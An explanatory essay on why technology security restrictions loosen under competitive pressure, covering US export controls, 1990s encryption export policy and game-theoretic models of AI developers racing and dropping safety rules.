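# Why security restrictions on technology loosen under competitive pressure

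## What security restrictions are and what counts as loosening them

A security restriction is a rule or promise that limits making, selling, studying or using a technology because of the harm it could do. Governments write most of them and companies write some. Many weaken over time, and one recurring reason is that the people who must follow a restriction, or the officials who wrote it, come to believe that it mainly helps rivals.

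A small example is the US control on anisotropic plasma dry etching machines, which use ionised gas to cut fine, straight-sided patterns into silicon wafers. The chips go into mobile networks and radars, so the United States required a licence to sell the machines to China. In July 2014 SEMI, the trade association for chip-equipment makers, told the US Commerce Department that Chinese firms already made comparable machines. Commerce officials visited one of the makers in China and a chip factory that used a Chinese tool. The department concluded in a Federal Register notice (2015) that China could get enough machines of comparable quality at home, and that keeping the control "would be ineffective in achieving its purpose". Allied governments agreed to drop the control, and a rule in the Federal Register (2016) deleted it from the US list.

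SEMI was making a competitiveness argument, the claim that a restriction harms those who obey it more than it hinders rivals or adversaries. Kuttner made the general version of this argument around 1990 in *Industrial Policy in Reverse*, writing that refusing an export licence does not keep a product out of circulation; "it merely denies the business to U.S. producers."

Loosening means any change that makes a restriction bind less. Repeal is the most obvious kind, but officials can also add an exemption, postpone a duty, stop enforcing a rule, or raise a threshold, the number above which a restriction applies. The 2016 rule that deleted the etching control also raised the performance level at which computers needed a licence, from 8.0 to 12.5 "weighted teraflops", a measure of trillions of calculations per second. Officials can also loosen a restriction without changing its text. In September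 2025 the State Department announced that it would reinterpret an international agreement on missile exports so that it could review sales of large drones as it reviews sales of fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that one reason the department gave was a wish to "advance U.S. competitiveness abroad".

### Who can change a restriction

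How easily a restriction loosens depends partly on its legal form, because the form settles whose consent a change needs.

An export licence is permission to send a product or technical knowledge abroad. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, but Congress has delegated the control of exports to the executive branch, as the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* explains. Departments can therefore loosen most export controls by publishing a new rule. For a few changes, the executive branch must notify Congress first, but it does not need its approval. Before raising the computer threshold in 2016, for example, the president had to send Congress a report and wait 60 days.

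An operating licence is permission to run something, such as a private Earth-imaging satellite. The regulator sets the conditions and can relax them, within any limits set by statute. A condition on research funding bars scientists from using a government agency's grants for certain experiments, or requires a review first. The agency or the White House can withdraw the condition without legislation, and it doesn't apply to privately funded laboratories.

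A statute is harder to undo than a company's promise. Only the legislature can repeal a statute, although courts can strike it down and an executive can neglect to enforce it. AI developers, for example, have published policies on the safeguards they will apply to dangerous models, and they can change them whenever they like unless a law or contract makes the policies binding.

### The two American export lists

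Even export licences differ greatly from one another. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) describes two separate systems that the United States built after the Second World War. The State Department controls military goods through the Munitions List. The Commerce Department handles dual-use goods, meaning those with both civilian and military uses, through the Commerce Control List. Trucks and copying machines are useful to armies too, and a government that blocked every such sale would have little foreign trade left. So Commerce was always supposed to weigh military risk against the chance that a foreign supplier would fill the order.

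The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) compared the two systems point by point. These were the differences that mattered most to an exporter:

| | Munitions List (State) | Commerce Control List (Commerce) |
|---|---|---|
| How the list defines items | Broad categories of "inherently military" goods, whatever the buyer's purpose | Performance parameters |
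| Deadline for a decision | None | 120 days |
| Grounds for refusal | Very general, such as the national interest | Specific, such as likely diversion to a banned country |
| Comparable foreign products | State may consider them or not | Commerce must consider them |
| Periodic review of the list | Not required | Required |
| Court review of licensing decisions | No | Yes |

Two of these rows need some caution. Kuttner had described the whole export system, including Commerce's half, as beyond challenge in court a few years earlier. The contrast over periodic review is also weaker in today's law than in the 1996 comparison, because the U.S. Code requires the president to "periodically review" the Munitions List to find items that no longer need control.

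The row on foreign products is better supported. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* gives the same reading of the munitions law. Diffie and Landau explain that officials can bar a munitions export they judge unwise, even if the buyer can get the same thing elsewhere. If an American firm proved that a French competitor sells an identical product, the State Department could still refuse the export.

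Moving an item from the Munitions List to the Commerce list is a loosening, even though the item remains on a control list, because the exporter gains a deadline, narrower grounds for refusal, and the right to have officials consider its argument about foreign competitors. The National Research Council found that, in practice, the government reviewed a Commerce-list encryption product only once, whereas munitions licences covered particular buyers. Citing the National Security Agency, the council's report lists nine "relaxations" of encryption controls between 1983 and 1996. Six of them moved, or proposed to move, a class of product to Commerce.

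Congress evidently considers such moves significant too. Since 2002 the U.S. Code has barred the president from removing any item from the Munitions List until 30 days after notifying two congressional committees, and the notice must describe any controls that will replace the old ones. The Congressional Record (2019) includes one such notice, a letter telling the Senate that the State Department intends to transfer several classes of items to the Commerce Department.

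Transferring a technology to another control list can loosen restrictions less than it appears to. When the president moved commercial encryption to the Commerce list in 1996, he also stopped the rule about foreign products from applying to those items.

### Foreign availability as a legal test

That rule is based on foreign availability, the existence of comparable products from suppliers outside the restricting country's control. *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, regulations from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs dual-use controls, sets out a four-part test for it. These regulations were still in force in June 2026. The item must be available in fact to the country in question, come from a non-US source, be comparable in quality (function, performance, service life and whatever else made the item worth controlling),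 and be available in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. For a country that the controls target, that means enough to meet its military needs, so that American sales would add nothing significant.

Any company can start the process by submitting evidence, even just a foreign manufacturer's catalogue. The department then has four months to decide. If it finds foreign availability, it must lift the national-security control, unless the president overrides the finding because lifting the control would harm national security. In that case, the president must also negotiate with the supplying countries' governments to end the supply.

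The legal weight of the test has risen and fallen. The U.S. Congress put an early version into law in 1977, with the president's exception already included. By 1988 the statute ruled out unilateral national-security controls on any item with foreign availability, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991). The 2018 law that replaced most of that statute is milder. In its *Statement of policy* in the U.S. Code, Congress observes only that unilateral controls on widely available items "generally are less effective". But Congress also wrote the lobbyists' competitiveness argument into the law, declaring that national security requires American firms to be competitive in global markets and ordering officials to evaluate the effect of controls on competitiveness "on an ongoing basis".

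Companies rarely seem to use the formal procedure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Office of Technology Evaluation* page on the programme lists only one assessment, the etching case. Most arguments about foreign suppliers presumably reach officials by less formal routes.

### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The other way to deal with foreign suppliers is to get their governments to adopt the same restriction. The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949 because, according to the National Academies, the United States recognized that controls would fail if buyers could get the same goods freely elsewhere. Its members included most of Western Europe and, later, Japan and Australia, and its main target was the Soviet bloc. CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has kept common lists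 of military and dual-use goods since 1996. It had 41 member states in 2015, not including China. Members change the lists by consensus, normally once a year, and each government then writes the changes into its own rules. Members cannot veto one another's individual sales, as they could under CoCom.

The need for consensus slows loosening as well as tightening. In the etching case, Commerce could not delete the control until the other members agreed. But three months after the finding about Chinese machines, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) made the controlled machines eligible for an existing licence exception for civilian buyers.

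### Telling the causes of a loosening apart

When a restriction loosens while rivals are catching up, competition is one of at least four possible explanations, and each should leave different evidence. The others include that somebody learned the risk was smaller than people had thought, that nobody could enforce the rule, and that politics unrelated to the technology ended it.

If competition causes a restriction to loosen, the people under the restriction should be the ones complaining, and they should name a rival. The change should come after the rival arrives and cover only roughly what the rival offers. The most telling evidence is therefore a similar item that has no foreign supplier and remains restricted.

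New evidence about the risk would justify loosening a restriction even without rivals. When that is the reason, there should be a test, incident record or intelligence assessment that changed someone's mind. In 2025 the State Department removed lead-free birdshot and some equipment that protects satellite navigation from jamming from the Munitions List. It had judged that they no longer gave a critical military or intelligence advantage, according to Crowell & Moring's *Department of State Issues Final Rule Effective Sept 15 2025 Updating ITAR*. That judgment does not depend on who else sells them.

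Foreign availability and unenforceability both leave the adversary with the technology, but it comes from different sources. Foreign availability means the adversary can buy an equivalent from a supplier the rule never covered, whereas an unenforceable rule fails to stop the restricted item itself from leaking out through smuggling, copying or resale. The evidence for unenforceability is therefore evasion, failed prosecutions and officials who cannot tell who is complying. Leakage can also lead people to call for tighter rules. When Commerce asked for comments on its 2022 chip controls, one person warned that Chinese factories could resell American equipment to military producers, and wanted much stricter rules.

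Unrelated politics covers changes of government, bargains over other issues and general campaigns against regulation. The signs of this cause are that the restriction is lifted along with unrelated rules, the timing fits an election better than a product launch, and the technical assessments have not changed.

The reasons companies and officials give are weak evidence of why a restriction loosened. A company petitioning the Commerce Department will cite foreign availability because the regulations favor that argument, while an official who wants to help an industry has every reason to talk about effectiveness instead. The timing and scope of a change are harder to misrepresent. A restriction may also loosen for several reasons at once. In June 1990 the first Bush administration agreed to free some computers, telecommunications equipment and machine tools from control. Kuttner credits pressure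 from allies, Congress and industry, together with the end of the Cold War, a combination of competition, politics and a changed threat. In such cases, one can usefully ask only whether the restriction would have loosened when it did without the rival.

The etching case is fairly clearly one of competition. The petitioners wanted "more equal access to foreign markets", according to Semiconductor Digest's *SEMI wins request for etch equipment export control review*. In its *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014), the Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public for evidence about Chinese products and estimates of what the control cost American companies. Nobody claimed that the machines no longer mattered for radars, and the published finding rests on Chinese production and doesn't mention smuggling.

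Later events mostly support this reading. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), Commerce added newer, more precise etching machines to the empty entry on its control list, and noted that only Wassenaar members could supply them. Commerce had dropped the earlier control when China had its own supply of the machines it covered, but China had no such supply of the newer ones. Still, foreign supply alone cannot explain why the control returned. American worries about China's military had grown in the meantime, and Commerce imposed the new chip-equipment controls before its Wassenaar partners had agreed to them, despite industry objections that foreign suppliers would fill the gap.

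The etching case is also easy to explain, because officials concluded that the old control no longer denied China anything. Removing such a restriction does little harm to security. Loosening a restriction that still keeps something from an adversary is harder to explain.

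## When a restriction costs its owner more than its target

A restriction can start to do its owner more harm than good while it still denies an adversary half of what it wants. Simple arithmetic shows how, though the numbers here are invented and nobody could measure the real ones so precisely.

Suppose a government bars its firms from selling a product to a rival state, the target. Let b be the security benefit of the ban if the target has no other supplier, and let c be the sales that the government's own firms lose. Let s be the share of the denied supply, from 0 to 1, that the target gets elsewhere. Foreign makers who fill those orders also grow and improve, so let g be the added harm if foreign industry replaces the whole supply. The net value of the ban is

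(1 − s)b − c − gs

and it falls to zero at s = (b − c)/(b + g).

With b = 100, c = 30 and g = 40, the ban is worth 70 when there is no foreign supplier. Each tenth of its supply that the target finds abroad lowers that value by 14, with 10 from lost benefit and 4 from added harm. The value reaches zero when the target finds half its supply abroad (s = 0.5). In the etching case, s was probably close to 1.

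A rising s is one way for a sound ban to go bad. A rising c is another. Suppose foreign supply stays at 0.3, which makes the ban worth 28 at first. If the target's market grows until the lost sales reach 58, the ban is worth nothing, even though the target can't get any larger share of its supply than before. (This assumes that b doesn't grow with the market, which it might.)

If the foreign industry already exists and would survive repeal, the government suffers the harm g whether or not it keeps the ban, so it should compare only (1 − s)b with c. With these numbers, it should keep the ban until s reaches 0.7. A lobbyist who cites the growth of foreign rivals as a reason for repeal assumes that repeal would shrink them or at least slow their growth.

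### Who estimates the foreign share

Officials can't observe the share s directly, so they act on an estimate. If the true share is 0.2, the ban is worth 42, but officials who believe the share is 0.6 will value it at −14 and lift it. They can also make the opposite mistake and keep a useless ban because they underestimate foreign industry.

The firms that bear the cost often supply the estimate, as the chip-equipment makers did in the etching case. They know their foreign competitors well, but they also gain if officials think s is high.

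Evidence from outside the industry can also be weak. *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by Congress's auditors at GAO, identifies a Stanford University study as a key element in the Clinton administration's decision to loosen controls on fast computers in the mid-1990s. The study assessed whether buyers could get such computers from foreign suppliers, and GAO found two significant limitations in it. In testimony on the same work, GAO reported that American makers had lost no sales to foreign competitors in the group of countries that included China and Russia. That proves little by itself, because American firms could by then sell there more freely. But GAO's analysis also suggested that those countries could not get unrestricted foreign machines capable of more than 2,000 million theoretical operations per second. If so, the administration acted on too high an estimate of what foreign suppliers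 could provide. The study's authors and the Defense Department responded to the criticism, and *Senate Hearing 105-871* includes GAO's replies.

Much of the argument over selling AI chips to China is likewise an argument about s.

### Two developers and one safety rule

An export ban has an owner and a target, but when two competing developers follow the same safety rule, each gives something up and each benefits from the other's restraint. Whether the rule lasts depends on what each developer would do if the other kept following it.

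This set-up adapts one from *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Developers A and B each keep or drop a safety rule that slows them down. If both keep it, neither gains on the other and each scores 0. If only one drops it, that developer wins the race. The winner gains 10 points and the loser loses 10. Dropping the rule also creates a risk of a disaster in which each loses 90 points. If both drop it, each has an even chance of winning, and the risk of disaster is the same as if only one had dropped it, because only the winner's system matters.

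When the risk of disaster is 5%, the expected payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

| | B keeps the rule | B drops the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the rule** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| **A drops the rule** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

A's payoff of 5, for instance, is a 95% chance of gaining 10 minus a 5% chance of losing 90. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither defected than if both did. If B keeps the rule, A gains 5 by dropping it. If B drops the rule, A can cut its loss from 14 to 4.5 by dropping it too. Mutual restraint is unstable, and a sincere promise from B wouldn't help, because A wants to drop the rule even when A is certain that B will keep it.

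Now raise the risk of disaster to 20% and change nothing else:

| | B keeps the rule | B drops the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the rule** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **A drops the rule** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. If A expects B to keep the rule, A wants to keep it too, since racing alone would lower its payoff from 0 to −10. Mutual restraint is therefore stable, but so is mutual racing, because a developer that holds back alone gets the worst payoff in the table. A should keep the rule only if it thinks B is at least 44% likely to do so. If the risk of disaster were 12%, A would need to be 81% sure.

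The game switches between an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma when the risk equals the prize divided by the sum of the prize and the loss from a disaster, which here is 10/100, or 10%. This makes it harder to tell why a restriction loosened. New evidence that a technology is safer than people thought can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, and competition then ends a rule that the evidence alone might not have ended.

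*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes two chief executives whose remarks at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 bear on which game AI companies are in. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Hassabis's answer fits the second table. Amodei's fits both, since players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. These answers are limited evidence, because neither man had to give anything up to make them.

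*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. The right-hand columns of the tables show how this can happen. Once B has dropped the rule, A faces the same risk of disaster whatever it does, so the harm from a disaster cancels out of A's comparison, leaving only the harm from losing the race. The size of the disaster gives A a reason for restraint only to the extent that A thinks its own restraint could prevent it.

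### How many racers, how hostile, how well informed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI in which developers choose how much safety to give up. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works, and if it doesn't work, everyone suffers a disaster. A team's enmity, e, is how much it minds a rival's success, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

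In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth e times the safety level. The team also loses ε/n, because it would have won one time in n anyway and those wins are now less safe. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives a safety level of μ/(en), and so a disaster probability of 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

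The paper has longer formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, the three formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

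Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk, and more teams usually raise it. Surprisingly, knowing where the other teams stand is also dangerous. When every team has this knowledge, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead divided by the level of enmity, so it takes large risks whenever the runner-up is close.

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) use the same model to test a remedy in which developers pledge a large share of any enormous profits to good causes. The pledge reduces the winner's advantage over the losers, so developers have less reason to cut corners.

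Later work has qualified the result on information. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out that rivals who learn each other's capabilities may also discover that one is far ahead, in which case they compete less. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a small lead nearly decides the race.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a contest between two states over time. The states learn about a technology in steps, with a fixed chance of advancing in each period. In every period they can wait, deploy the most powerful version they can build, or, if they know enough, deploy a weaker version that they understand better. A more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that hurts both. A state that reaches the third and highest level of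 knowledge can deploy without risk, which gives states a reason to wait.

The first main result is that making a technology safer can raise the total risk. In one example with low enmity, both states deploy their most powerful version immediately if the risk of disaster is below about 17%. Above about 20%, neither does so until one of them has mastered the technology. A safety improvement that lowers the risk past one of these thresholds leads states to deploy sooner than they otherwise would. Below 17%, further improvements reduce the total risk because the states are already deploying their most powerful versions.

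The second result is that the lagging state gambles on its inferior version if enmity is high and that version has a decent chance of success. In that case, the race becomes safer if the laggard catches up, because it can then get the same performance at less risk. A laggard with no realistic chance, or one that doesn't much mind losing, waits.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioural support for this. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they also reacted to their opponent's previous move. However, a stylised game is only modest evidence about governments.

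Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, disagree with Stafford and colleagues about close races. They give two states a single choice between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing, and find that the temptation to race is strongest when the states are nearly level. The results probably differ because Stafford and colleagues let level rivals deploy a weaker and safer version, whereas Roussel and colleagues allow only a pause or a race. Roussel and colleagues also describe a case in which the leader pauses out of fear of catastrophe and the laggard races on because it sees a chance to overtake.

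### Rivals who can watch and respond

In the payoff tables, each developer moves once and can't react. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms instead adjust their speed of development continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits.

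The outcome depends on the risk of disaster per unit of time. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and v the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the risk is below (1 − v)(α − β), firms cannot sustain a slow pace. If it is above (1 − v)α, all-out racing is not an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. Between the two cutoffs, racing and restraint are both stable, as in the assurance game. This middle range is (1 − v)β wide, so it exists only because each firm's progress lowers the other's profits.

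In the middle range, each firm holds back because it expects the other to notice cheating and start racing. If firms can hide their progress until they release a product, a firm that cheats builds a lead before its rival can respond, and restraint fails once the delay is long enough. The apparent conflict with Armstrong and colleagues arises because the teams in their model learn about one another before making a single choice, so no team can use the information to respond to a rival's cheating.

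Faster detection doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that cannot restart after stopping and aren't sure their rival is rational. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm would rather wait to see the other stop than stop first.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates that three competing labs would take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%. If only one lab slowed down, its rivals would slow only part of the way, and the industry would get only part of the benefit.

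These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario, then sets the strength of competition at whatever level makes labs race that fast. The conclusion that competition explains most of the speed therefore depends partly on the assumed speed. The point about one lab acting alone depends less on the exact numbers. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed, so each lab still gains as much by going faster.

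In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off.

### What the models leave out

In the break-even model, the ban doesn't affect s. In practice, a ban can raise s by giving foreign firms a protected market, and diplomacy can lower it if the governments of other supplier countries agree to the same ban. The model also includes only two choices, keeping the ban or dropping it, but officials can also loosen it partway.

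In their race model, Stafford and colleagues fix the speed of research and give it no cost, so states can't exhaust themselves or drop out. Where several outcomes are possible, they study the least dangerous one. Gan counts only the labs' own stakes, not those of customers or anyone else a catastrophe would hurt. Players in the race models also tend to know the true dangers, whereas Roussel and colleagues note that states act on the costs they perceive.

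These models leave out politics inside each state, which is their most serious omission for explaining why governments loosen restrictions. They treat a state as a single decision-maker that bears both the losses from restraint and the harm from disaster. With an export control, the cost c falls on a few firms that know exactly what they are losing, while the benefit b is spread across a whole population that may never notice it. Those firms have a reason to lobby against the control even when s is low and the control is worth far more than it costs.

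## Foreign substitutes: encryption exports, 1992–2000

American software companies spent much of the 1990s lobbying against limits on encryption exports. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. The US government intercepts other countries' communications and wanted to be able to read as many of them as possible. It kept most encryption on the Munitions List, where exporters' complaints about foreign competitors carried the least weight.

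The export control also weakened encryption inside the United States, where no law limited it. Diffie and Landau note that the typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and supporting a second version of a product was expensive. Many companies therefore sold the weak export version to everyone. Netscape put strong encryption in the boxed copy of its web browser, but far more Americans used the weaker copy anyone could download, according to the National Research Council. This gave privacy groups and American customers their own reasons to side with the software industry.

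### Why each bit doubles the work

A key is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1. A one-bit key has two possible values and a two-bit key has four. Every further bit doubles the number, because each existing string can be followed by either a 0 or a 1. Someone who knows nothing about the key can only try the possibilities one by one, so each added bit doubles the work of guessing while adding almost no work for the key's owner.

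In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) broke a 40-bit key in eight days with a single $83,000 graphics computer. The computer tried about 830,000 keys a second, so trying all 2^40 keys (about 1.1 trillion) would have taken about 15 days. Eight days is typical, because on average the right key turns up halfway through the search.

A 56-bit key has 16 more bits and takes 2^16, or 65,536, times longer. These are the times for trying every key at the student's speed, for the four key lengths that mattered most in the policy debate:

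| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 2,750 years |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 700,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.3 × 10^25 years |

The table is based on one machine, a cipher with no shortcuts and a key chosen at random, but attackers soon used many machines. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, took eight days to break the 40-bit key on a test order to Netscape's online shop, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. By January 1997 someone had broken a 40-bit key in 3.5 hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*.

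That year codebreakers also publicly broke the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the 56-bit cipher that the US government had adopted in 1977. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, later helped break a 56-bit key in 22 hours and 15 minutes, using nearly 100,000 personal computers. The Congressional Research Service dates this attack to July 1998 and puts the cost at under $250,000, but it seems to have confused an attack that month with a faster one in January 1999.

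These demonstrations showed customers that the encryption Americans were allowed to export was weak, which made any foreign product with longer keys more attractive. They did not show that strong encryption was safe to export.

### Forty bits, then a spare key

The 40-bit limit came from a 1992 deal. RSA Data Security, a maker of encryption software, agreed with the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreaking agency, that products using either of two RSA ciphers would get quick export approval if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. The National Research Council looked for an analytical basis for the number, found none, and thought it was most likely a political compromise.

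The compromise can't have pleased either side much. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of the time could find a 40-bit key in about a month, which is too soon to protect a company's product plans. But widespread use of 40-bit encryption could also have hurt the NSA. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record, and it can't select them by content if they are encrypted. If even a few percent of the world's traffic had been encrypted, the agency would have had trouble finding what it wanted.

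In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed key escrow, a system in which a third party keeps a copy of each key and gives it to investigators who have legal authority. The first version was the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Two federal agencies would each hold part of the key. In the break-even model, key escrow was supposed to reduce c, the sales that American firms lost, without reducing b, the security benefit. That could work only if foreigners bought the chips, and a foreign buyer with any alternative had little reason to choose a product whose keys were held by American agencies. Few Americans wanted it either, and almost nobody outside the government adopted Clipper after it became a standard for the government's own sensitive telephone calls in 1994.

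The administration then kept the idea of spare keys but changed who could hold them. In 1994 it agreed to consider private companies as key holders, and in 1995 it offered easier export of software with keys of up to 64 bits if an approved party held copies of the keys. In 1996 it began calling the policy "key recovery", stressing that spare keys help people who lose their own, and it let some organizations hold their own spares.

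In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years, after a single government review, if they promised to develop products with key recovery. Licences would last six months, and a company that made no progress would lose its licence. Products that already had key recovery could use keys of any length.

A month later President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce list, without that list's usual rule about foreign products. He declared that exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad (quoted in the *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) of the Bureau of Export Administration, now the Bureau of Industry and Security). His order also kept the question out of the courts. The government therefore did not have to loosen the control, however many foreign products were available, and the industry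 would have to win the argument politically.

Many companies accepted the bargain, at least officially. Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control* describes an alliance of eleven firms, including Apple, IBM and RSA, that formed to develop key recovery and grew to more than fifty. It is unclear how many of them sincerely supported it. In September 1997 RSA's chief executive, Jim Bidzos, attacked key recovery in the *New York Times* while his company belonged to the alliance.

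Key recovery also depended on other governments requiring it, since buyers could otherwise turn to a country that didn't. In 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, issued guidelines that allowed its members to require access to keys but did not recommend it. That October, the European Commission expressed strong reservations about key recovery.

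In September 1998 the administration dropped its condition for 56-bit products. After one review, companies could export them anywhere except seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. They could also sell stronger products to banks, insurers, health providers and online merchants in many countries. But codebreakers had already broken 56-bit keys in public, and customers worldwide had come to expect 128 bits. Diffie and Landau call the change "too little, too late".

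The administration had more success that December, when it persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to change their common rules. The members freed all products with keys of up to 56 bits. They also set a 64-bit limit for mass-market encryption software, closing a gap that had let them export it with keys of any length. This tightened the rules for countries that had used the gap, in an attempt to reduce s, the share of supply that buyers could find elsewhere. However, members only had to review stronger products before export and were not required to refuse a sale.

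### What the surveys counted

The industry relied largely on lists of foreign encryption products to make its case. In 1993 the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, found 143 foreign products and 133 American ones. At least 48 of the foreign products used DES, but the association described only 15 as mass-market programs. Trusted Information Systems, a security company, had listed 1,181 products worldwide by March 1996. When it briefed the National Research Council, about 450 of the products on its list were foreign. The company thought these seemed comparable in quality to American products.

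The National Research Council checked this by reading some of the brochures and manuals the company had collected, and it found that many foreign products were badly designed. One manual suggested "billbum" as a possible key for a user named Bill. Another product, a British program, accepted single-character keys and advised against using fewer than six characters. It used only letters and digits and ignored case, so a six-character key had 36^6, or about 2.2 billion, possible values. A computer guessing at the MIT student's speed would try them all in 44 minutes, however strong the cipher was.

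Trusted Information Systems had obtained working copies of fewer than a tenth of the products on its list. The foreign products may have been worse than their brochures suggested, since brochures presumably show a product at its best. But American products weren't clearly better. A reviewer with no training in cryptography tried eight popular American programs and opened the protected files of four of them in under two hours.

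The surveys' more serious weakness was that they counted separate encryption programs alongside encryption built into software that people already used. Few users will install an extra program and learn to manage keys, but millions will use whatever encryption comes with their browser or word processor. A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, released in January 1996, looked for foreign general-purpose software with built-in encryption and found none. Largely for this reason, the National Research Council concluded that American controls had slowed the spread of encryption. But it also noted that encryption was little used in the United States either, so lack of interest explained part of the result, and that major powers designed their own ciphers, which American export rules could not affect.

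In 1996, s was already close to 1 for the most capable foreign governments but much lower for ordinary companies and individuals, so a single figure for "foreign availability" would have hidden the difference.

In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999), Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues counted 805 foreign products from 35 countries, up from 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used ciphers stronger than DES. The researchers judged foreign and American products to be of comparable quality on average, based on products that one of the research groups had bought or downloaded over the years.

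These numbers call for caution because Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry lobbying group, helped pay for the survey, and two of the researchers worked for Network Associates, which sold encryption software. The survey also contained no evidence about how many people abroad used the products, as the *New York Times* pointed out. A buyer needs only one good product, so whether any of the 167 strong ones was easy to use matters more than the total of 805.

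The survey's better evidence concerns particular foreign firms that got around the integration problem. Baltimore Technologies, based in London and Dublin, sold a program that diverted traffic from American browsers through its own 128-bit encryption, so customers could keep the popular American software and add the strength that the export rules had removed. Brokat, a German company, entered online banking because German banks could not get strong enough encryption in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. According to a presidential advisory panel whose report Hoffman and colleagues reprint, it soon had half the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in a tenth of Brokat's revenue or less, so the restriction had given the company an opening to sell mostly other software.

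Nobody could measure the economic cost of the export controls. The National Research Council's estimates of the affected market differed by a factor of more than 100, from the few hundred million dollars a year that customers spent on dedicated security products to the many tens of billions they spent on everything that might include encryption. Lost sales were also hard to count, because a customer who expected trouble with an American licence might never contact an American seller. An industry figure of $160 million for 1993 covered only known losses, so it is not comparable with a think tank's 1998 forecast of $35 billion to $96 billion in economic losses by 2002.

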